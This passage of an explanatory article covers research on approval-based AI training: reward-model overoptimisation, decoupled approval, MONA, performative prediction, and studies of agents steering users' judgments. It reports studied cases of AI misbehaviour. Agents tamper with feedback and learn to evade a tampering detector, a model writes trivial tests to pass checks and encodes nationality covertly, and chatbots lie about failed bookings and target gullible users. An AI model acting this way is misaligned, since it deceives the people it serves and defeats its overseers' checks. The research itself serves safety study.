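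Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reassessed the proposal in 2026. He rejects the training methods Christiano later developed for it, in which people and copies of an AI work together to train a stronger AI, because he doesn't think they can produce very powerful systems. But he thinks the original idea may be worth saving. In his view, its main advantage is that the judge evaluates each plan by their present values, so a plan to manipulate the judge gets a low score before the agent can carry it out.

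Byrnes sees two obstacles. An AI considers far too many plans for a person to inspect, so it needs a learned model of its supervisor's judgment, and that model may differ from the supervisor's actual judgment in ways that matter. The model would also be limited by what the supervisor knows. If the AI is inventing a new technology, the supervisor may not understand the terms of the plan, let alone know whether it will work.

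Byrnes's evidence that the idea can work comes from human psychology. Someone who admires an honest person may take pride in being honest, and may feel ashamed merely to consider deceiving that person, even if the deception would succeed. The imagined approval of an admired person can therefore affect which plans an intelligent mind chooses. This doesn't show that developers could build such a mechanism or that it would be reliable, as people sometimes do deceive those they admire. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the idea leads to a safe design.

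### Why the highest score is usually too high

Even an unbiased predictor overrates the actions an agent picks. Suppose each score is the true value of an action plus a random error. An action can reach the top of the list because it is good or because its error is large, and usually both have contributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which the true values and the errors are independent and follow normal distributions. If both average zero,

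expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

If errors vary as much as true values do, an action with a score of 4 has an expected true value of only 2.

In this simple case, more searching still helps. The agent gets less than the scores promise, but the true value of its choice keeps rising. For it to fall, some of the errors must be of a different kind. Suppose that one possible action in 1,000 is a disaster that the predictor badly misjudges, with a score of 10 and a true value of −10. All other actions have true values and errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent takes the highest-scoring action, the averages are as follows:

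| Actions compared | Chance of a disaster | Score of the choice | True value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | −5.5 |

This is *overoptimisation*, selecting so hard for a high score that the true quality falls. Every row uses the same predictor, which is wrong about the same rare actions. A developer who tested it on a few hundred random actions would probably miss the problem.

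One remedy is to search less hard. A *quantiliser*, a design by Jessica Taylor that Filan raises in the interview, picks an action at random from, for example, the top-scoring tenth instead of taking the top one. In the table's example, disasters make up 1% of that tenth, so the average true value is about 1.1 however many actions the agent can consider. Lindner thought the approach reasonable but said researchers don't yet know how well it works in practice.

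### Gao and colleagues' measurements

Gao and colleagues measured how far true quality falls as an AI system optimises a reward model. Asking people to judge all the results would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one.

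To measure how hard they had optimised, they used the *KL divergence*, which is zero if training has not changed the system's behaviour and grows as the new behaviour becomes less like the old. Specifically, it is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new system gives. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, which gives a divergence of

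KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward, measured from the starting system, closely followed

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly overoptimisation erodes it. Both constants depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak comes at about 150 answers. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The researchers worked out the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

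Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation because they started out better, and their true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the original model as for smaller ones. The researchers also tried a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in their experiments it helped no more than stopping training early.

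Collecting new judgments during training should help more. If a developer divides the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k, or 2.3βd for ten rounds. This prediction assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and the researchers didn't test it.

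These experiments used a reward model in place of people, so they measure only how well one model copies another. They leave out the errors that raters make, which would widen the gap between the score and what people want.

### Later results on overoptimisation

Overoptimisation also affects newer methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's choices to measure quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods as well. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

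Gao and colleagues had not found a clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

The first term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. A developer can therefore do no better than find the best of those 2M answers. If quality follows a normal distribution, the expected advantage of the best of n answers over the average grows as √(log n). By this formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by just 41%.

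The formula also indicates that K, the limit on optimisation, should grow in step with log M, because a lower limit wastes some of the data and a higher one risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data by having a 70-billion-parameter reward model, instead of people, label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model they trained, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain and log M explained 99.0%, so that experiment can't distinguish the two. Tests with larger reward models favoured the square root. When the labels included random errors, the fit fell to about 95% to 96%. The researchers only selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, and didn't train a language model against the rewards.

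Given these results, data alone is unlikely to remove overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues report that earlier work found pessimistic scores and ensembles can reduce it.

### Decoupled approval

An agent may also earn a high score by interfering with the feedback. If an assistant can edit the file that stores its user's ratings, training will reward edits that raise them. Asking a person to approve each action beforehand would prevent this, because the person would rate the action before it could change the rating, but they would have to rate actions as quickly as the agent proposes them.

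Uesato and colleagues proposed *decoupled approval*, which does not require the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks the judge about the other, and training uses the judge's answer only to adjust the probability of the action it asked about.

Suppose an assistant does honest work half the time and edits the ratings file the other half. Honest work has a true approval of 1 and editing has a true approval of 0, but editing adds 10 to the next rating recorded.

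| Average recorded rating | Honest work | Editing the file |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rates the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Judge rates a separate action | 6 | 5 |

In the second row, the assistant edits the file half the time whichever action the judge is rating, so both ratings rise by an average of 5. Honest work is still rated 1 higher, so training makes it more common. The researchers proved that this holds whenever tampering adds the same amount to every action's rating.

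That assumption often fails. An assistant might send its user an article about the benefits of deleting old files, which would raise her rating of deletion but not of other actions. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can still help if the agent rarely takes such actions, but they haven't proved it. Decoupling also makes the judge's job harder, because she has to imagine the consequences of an action that the agent didn't take.

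The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented the agent's feedback, which it could change by pushing the blocks. The approval came from a network that the researchers had trained with the true rewards, and it did not account for tampering.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
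| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with feedback the agent couldn't change | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval one step at a time. Agents trained this way moved the blocks when they came across them but didn't seek them out. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering and brought the rate down to that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering.

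The penalty failed because the agent learned to avoid detection. The detector had worked almost perfectly on an agent that wasn't trained against it. The agent trained with the penalty spun between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The experiment simulated a judge who was always available and knew the task well. Training took about 100 million steps. At three seconds per judgment, one person would need more than nine years without a break to rate an action at every step. A developer would therefore need an approval predictor and would have to accept its errors.

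### MONA

An agent can also cheat by using an early step to make a later one look better. Suppose an assistant writes a checklist for a tidy folder and then tidies the folder, and the developer rewards each step. A thorough checklist earns 0.9 but is hard to satisfy, so the tidying earns 0.5. A lenient checklist earns 0.8, and the tidying then earns a perfect 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards, so it favours the lenient checklist by 1.8 to 1.4.

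Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prevent this by passing no reward back from later steps. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent maximises

immediate reward + supervisor's foresight approval

for each step separately. In the example, the thorough checklist wins by 0.9 to 0.8. The agent can still learn long plans, but only because the supervisor expects each step to be useful, and not because the plan turned out to earn a high reward. The supervisor therefore doesn't have to detect the cheating. She only has to give the first step of an honest plan a higher rating than the first step of a dishonest one.

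The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model's programs earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

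This success depended partly on the checker. As Filan points out, a trivial test can be correct, so rewarding correctness alone would not discourage trivial tests under MONA. Lindner, who worked on the experiment, replied that the checker probably favoured thorough tests slightly, although it wasn't instructed to. He thinks a human supervisor would do the same.

In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its wording. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and used the difference to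 decide. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model was as accurate as possible without that information.

In the third setting, an agent pushed boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the game when it detected the first box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this. MONA agents trained with accurate approval pushed in only one box. When the researchers added errors to the approval, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task reliably, but with a suitable planning distance they could still get good results without cheating.

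### MONA's failures and its cost

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The developers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. Shorter steps give the agent fewer chances to cheat, but needing approval for each one also gives it less freedom to find good solutions. Lindner recommends using the longest step in which the agent couldn't do catastrophic or irreversible harm.

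The protection also disappears if approval depends on a step's actual results. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the copy's result as the approval for the summary. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the copy responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues expect the safest approval to come from a supervisor who predicts how useful a step will be without seeing its results.

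Prediction can bring back the same problem, as Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued in 2020. If a supervisor correctly foresees that a plan will end well by her standards, but not that it works by deceiving her, she will approve of the first step. Filan notes that the danger is greatest when the supervisor has partial foresight, since one who foresees nothing won't reward the plan and one who foresees everything will reject it. Prediction markets could give supervisors this partial foresight, because traders may correctly forecast a high rating without revealing how the agent will get it. Lindner accepts that such plans could earn approval under MONA but thinks training is much less likely to find them.

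Farquhar and colleagues disagree with using hindsight feedback because it depends on outcomes, although it made Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots more honest. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to use foresight approval and find other ways to prevent deception within a step. Which approach is safer depends on whether an agent is more likely to exploit the judge's ignorance now or to influence the evidence she sees later.

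It is also unclear how well MONA works when a learned model supplies the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in the camera setting. One classifier estimated the chance that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it was part of the cheating strategy, and the agent's reward was the first estimate minus the second. The best version never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. In the original researchers' data, MONA with perfect approval succeeded 99.9% of the time, while ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time.

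Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results come from single runs. The agent had barely learned to push a box, so it had little opportunity to block the camera, and the absence of cheating is only weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Longer training might improve the agent's performance or bring the cheating back.

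Even with good approval, MONA gives up strategies whose value the supervisor can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant, and a supervisor judging it in advance would probably not have rewarded it. The researchers intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they considered limited and usually detectable.

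Nobody has measured this loss in performance in a realistic setting. Lindner said that his team had hoped to test MONA on more complex tasks, but the language models available when the project began were not good enough at them. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from a player at the level of a strong amateur, then measuring how much better than that player it becomes, which is possible because Go has an objective winner.

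## When the AI changes the reaction it predicts

An agent that talks to its judge can change her opinion, so its prediction that she will approve may come true only because it influenced her. Suppose an assistant proposes deletions without comment, and its users approve 70% of them. The developer releases a version that argues for every proposal, for example by claiming that old drafts slow down searches and that hardly anyone misses them. Users now approve 90%, although the proposals are no better.

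The old predictor's estimate is now 20 points too low, so the developer retrains it on the new answers. It then predicts 90% approval, which matches the actual rate, so it is perfectly calibrated. It also looks more accurate than before, because nearly unanimous answers are easier to predict.

The users may be worse off, though. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 proposals are good, and users originally approved exactly those. The arguments then persuade them to approve 200 bad ones as well. If a good deletion is worth 1 to the user and a bad one is worth −5, the total value falls from 700 to −300.

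### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default on a loan may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers ordinarily fit a model to a fixed distribution of data. Here the distribution depends on the model in use, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. They judge each model on the data that results from using it:

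performative risk(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data the first model produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A developer can check stability with data from the current model. Optimality is harder to check because it depends on the data that other models would have produced, as *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains.

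The assistant's predictor can have two stable versions. Suppose the assistant argues for a proposal only if its predicted approval is at least 80%:

| Predicted approval | Assistant argues? | Actual approval | Brier score | Value to users per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | No | 70% | 0.21 | 700 |
| 90% | Yes | 90% | 0.09 | −300 |

Both versions are stable, because each leads to the answers that confirm it. The second is performatively optimal because it has the lowest possible Brier score, but it is much worse for the users. In this theory, the best model overall is the one that predicts most accurately, and it can do so by making people more predictable.

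An optimal model may not be calibrated. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 72.2% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 72.2% of the time. A forecast of 75% has a slightly lower average squared error, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

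Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function is smooth and bowl-shaped and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. Otherwise, it may never converge. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining does converge, but on the model with the highest performative risk.

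*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the truth, so good predictions don't rule out influence.

Some influence is desirable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors predict disease partly to prevent it. Similarly, an assistant that predicts its user would refuse to let it permanently delete some drafts can avoid the refusal by archiving them instead.

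### Anthropic's trial with professional analysts

The rise from 70% to 90% is invented, but a randomised trial in 2026 found that an agent's arguments can have a much larger effect. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by recruiting 50 professionals who use data to work out cause and effect. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code estimating how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended either extending or ending the programme.

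The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- compare the farms' productivity after adjusting for their differences, or compare how much it changed over time;
- assess all member farms or only those in the programme;
- count every farm equally or in proportion to its production.

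A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each of these decisions and in the final recommendation, but the participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent favoured, so this difference can't be due to the agent picking the better option.

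Many participants probably had no opinion at first. The agent stated its position first in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But participants who had already chosen a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report.

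The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. But the sides the agent had taken on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an agent can influence a decision indirectly through the steps leading up to it. Similarly, an assistant that asks permission to delete "outdated" drafts may already have influenced the answer by choosing which drafts to call outdated.

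Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the AI agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the AI agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. People can be just as unaware of influences other than AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which manipulated asking prices swayed estate agents as much as students, but the estate agents largely denied it. Developers therefore can't rely on users to report how much an assistant has influenced them.

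A predictor trained on these analysts' choices would mostly learn what the agent had recommended. Suppose analysts would otherwise divide evenly between two measures of productivity, but the agent always recommends harvest per hectare. The logs might then show 86% choosing it, and a developer could mistake this for a strong preference among analysts. Claude Code does have consistent preferences of this kind, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs when it wasn't assigned a side. The researchers warn that teams using the same model could reach a false consensus.

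An ordinary agent would probably have less influence than the one in the trial, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a side. The trial also covered only one task, with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in data analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

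Following the agent also wasn't necessarily a mistake, since both options were defensible. Serious flaws appeared in 55% of analyses without AI and 6% of those with it, and the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Analysts may reasonably trust an agent that codes better than they do, but that skill doesn't make its choice between two defensible measures better than theirs.

### Training on users' reactions

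Herdağdelen and colleagues told their agent to argue for a side, but training an agent on people's approval can also teach it to influence them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, small and old by current standards. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the Llama model on the best- and worst-rated replies and repeated the process several times.

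The chatbot learned to respond to a failed booking by claiming that it had succeeded or by talking the user out of the trip. It also learned to encourage simulated users who were tempted by drugs or theft, and to leave out the risks when other users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those unsure users who went ahead had a good experience and could then rate later replies more highly, so the chatbot gained approval by changing what they did.

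In the conversations that resembled therapy, the researchers then made only some users gullible, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when just 2% were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour only with them. A simple example illustrates why this can happen. Suppose ordinary users approve of 80% of honest replies and 30% of flattering ones, while gullible users do the reverse. With 2% gullible users, the average approval is:

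| Chatbot's behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 79% |
| Flatters everyone | 31% |
| Flatters only gullible users | 80% |

Training for approval favours the third kind of chatbot, but a developer who looks only at the average would see almost no difference between it and the first. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem in the experiment either. When 2% of users were gullible, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

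Personal approval predictors use information about the judge. This information can help an assistant respect a user's wish to keep every draft, but it can also help the assistant find the users who are easiest to persuade. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are less exposed to such targeting, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

Later evidence from real people supports part of what Williams and colleagues found with simulated users. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered ordinary users, and Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots misled real people. But neither case was a test of whether training singles out a gullible minority.

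### Recommender systems that shift preferences

Carroll had already studied a similar problem in recommender systems, which can change what people like by choosing what they see. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares a system trained only to satisfy its simulated users with one that also received a penalty for shifting their preferences. The researchers scored the recommendations by three sets of preferences:

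| Preferences used for scoring | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had after using the system | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Those they started with | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Those they would have had after random recommendations | −1.83 | 4.43 |

Without the penalty, the system scored well only when judged by the preferences it had helped to create. The penalty reduced that score by 14% but greatly improved the other two. A company that measures its current users' satisfaction would see only the first row, and might conclude that the penalty made the system worse.

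### Which self's approval counts

The table raises a question that more data can't answer. If a person's preferences change, an assistant could follow the ones she has now, the ones she had earlier, or the ones she would have had without its influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a person at time t by θₜ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Two ways of adding up her approval of an agent's actions are:

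Changing self: Σ approval of action t by θₜ
Earlier self: Σ approval of action t by θ₀

The argument for judging each outcome by a person's preferences at the time is that she has to live with the results and may have learned from experience. If someone takes up the piano reluctantly and comes to love it, her early reluctance shouldn't count for ever. But this standard rewards an agent for making people easier to please. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so he rates the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. After three conspiracy theories, the total is +100, so the agent gains by converting him.

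The main argument for following the user's earlier self is that an agent can't change preferences she had before it first acted. Following her earlier self can also help her keep a commitment. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later asks it to help her order some. But she may have good reasons for changing her mind. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when he first uses the agent, following his earlier self means showing him conspiracy material indefinitely, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. The researchers call this *lock-in*. According to MIT IDE, Schrage makes a similar objection to agents that are perfectly aligned with what a person wanted yesterday.

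A person can also ask an AI to influence them and later regret it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life he had chosen.

Christiano's approval-directed agent uses the person's judgment at the time of each action, before the action can change it. It would therefore not show Bob the first conspiracy theory, and it wouldn't have to keep following preferences he no longer holds. Preferences can still drift. A user might approve each of a hundred small steps towards automatic deletion, although she would have rejected the final arrangement at the start.

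If an AI follows what a person would have wanted without its influence, it has no incentive to change her, and she can still change for other reasons. But nobody can observe what she would have wanted without an assistant she has used for a year, and colleagues, advertisements and other software would have influenced her anyway. This standard also ignores useful influence. If the assistant tells her that a folder holds the only copy of a chapter, she may refuse a deletion she would otherwise have approved. The standard would follow the approval, even though the refusal is a better guide to what she wants.

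Carroll and colleagues argue that mathematics alone may not determine whose approval should count, because the same numbers can describe good and bad influence. For example, Bob's ratings would be identical if the agent had persuaded him to do physiotherapy exercises that he hated at first and later valued. They compared eight objectives for an agent and found problems with all of them. Some led to undesirable influence, while others were so restrictive that doing nothing was often the only optimal behaviour. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

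### Measuring and limiting influence

To estimate how users would react without an argument, a developer can withhold it from some of them at random. If 100 users each see one proposal without an argument, another 100 each see one with an argument, and approval is 70% in the first group and 90% in the second, the 20-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 72% would require about 8,000 users in each group. Such a small effect could still matter if the assistant produces it every day.

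This comparison measures the effect of one argument but not the effect of months of earlier conversations, which may already have made both groups more tolerant of deletion. Judgments collected before people first used the assistant would avoid that problem, but they would eventually become outdated.

The developer also has to find out whether the arguments informed people or merely persuaded them, and can test this by including some clearly bad proposals. If the arguments raise approval of good deletions from 80% to 95% and leave approval of bad ones at 5%, they are probably helping users decide. If approval of both rises, the developer shouldn't treat the extra approvals as evidence that the proposals are good.

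Penalising changes in preferences worked in the recommender experiment, but it requires a model of how people's preferences would otherwise develop. If that model is wrong, the penalty may allow harmful influence or discourage useful advice. A penalty on every change would discourage an assistant from telling its user about the chapter. A developer could instead shorten the period over which the agent plans, as MONA does. This removes the incentive to accept Bob's −100 now for later ratings of +100, but Carroll and colleagues warn that a shorter planning period can create other incentives to influence people.

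Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest more neutral ways for an agent to present a decision, such as giving the best argument for each option or asking for the user's opinion first. Asking first may not be enough on its own, because participants who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Even an agent that presents two options fairly can influence the user by choosing which two to present.

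Another approach is to show people which decisions an agent made without consulting them. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes two studies in which this made people defer less and consider more alternatives, but also took them more time or mental effort. Neither study involved real stakes or compared this approach with asking questions beforehand. If users dislike the extra work, a developer who trains an assistant on their immediate approval could end up removing the feature that helps them think for themselves.

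Judges who have never spoken to the agent can assess its proposals without hearing its arguments for them. If they approve 70% of the proposals and users approve 90%, the agent may be persuading users to accept bad ones. However, users may know something about their own files that the judges don't, so the difference justifies investigating but doesn't prove manipulation.

Language models are cheaper judges, but Williams and colleagues had mixed results with them. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the chatbot's training data, which often reduced harmful behaviour. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

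An AI judge may also share the agent's preferences. If both use the same underlying model, the judge may approve the agent's usual choice for the same reason the agent made it. Human judges are a better check on this, provided they don't regularly take advice from the same model at work.
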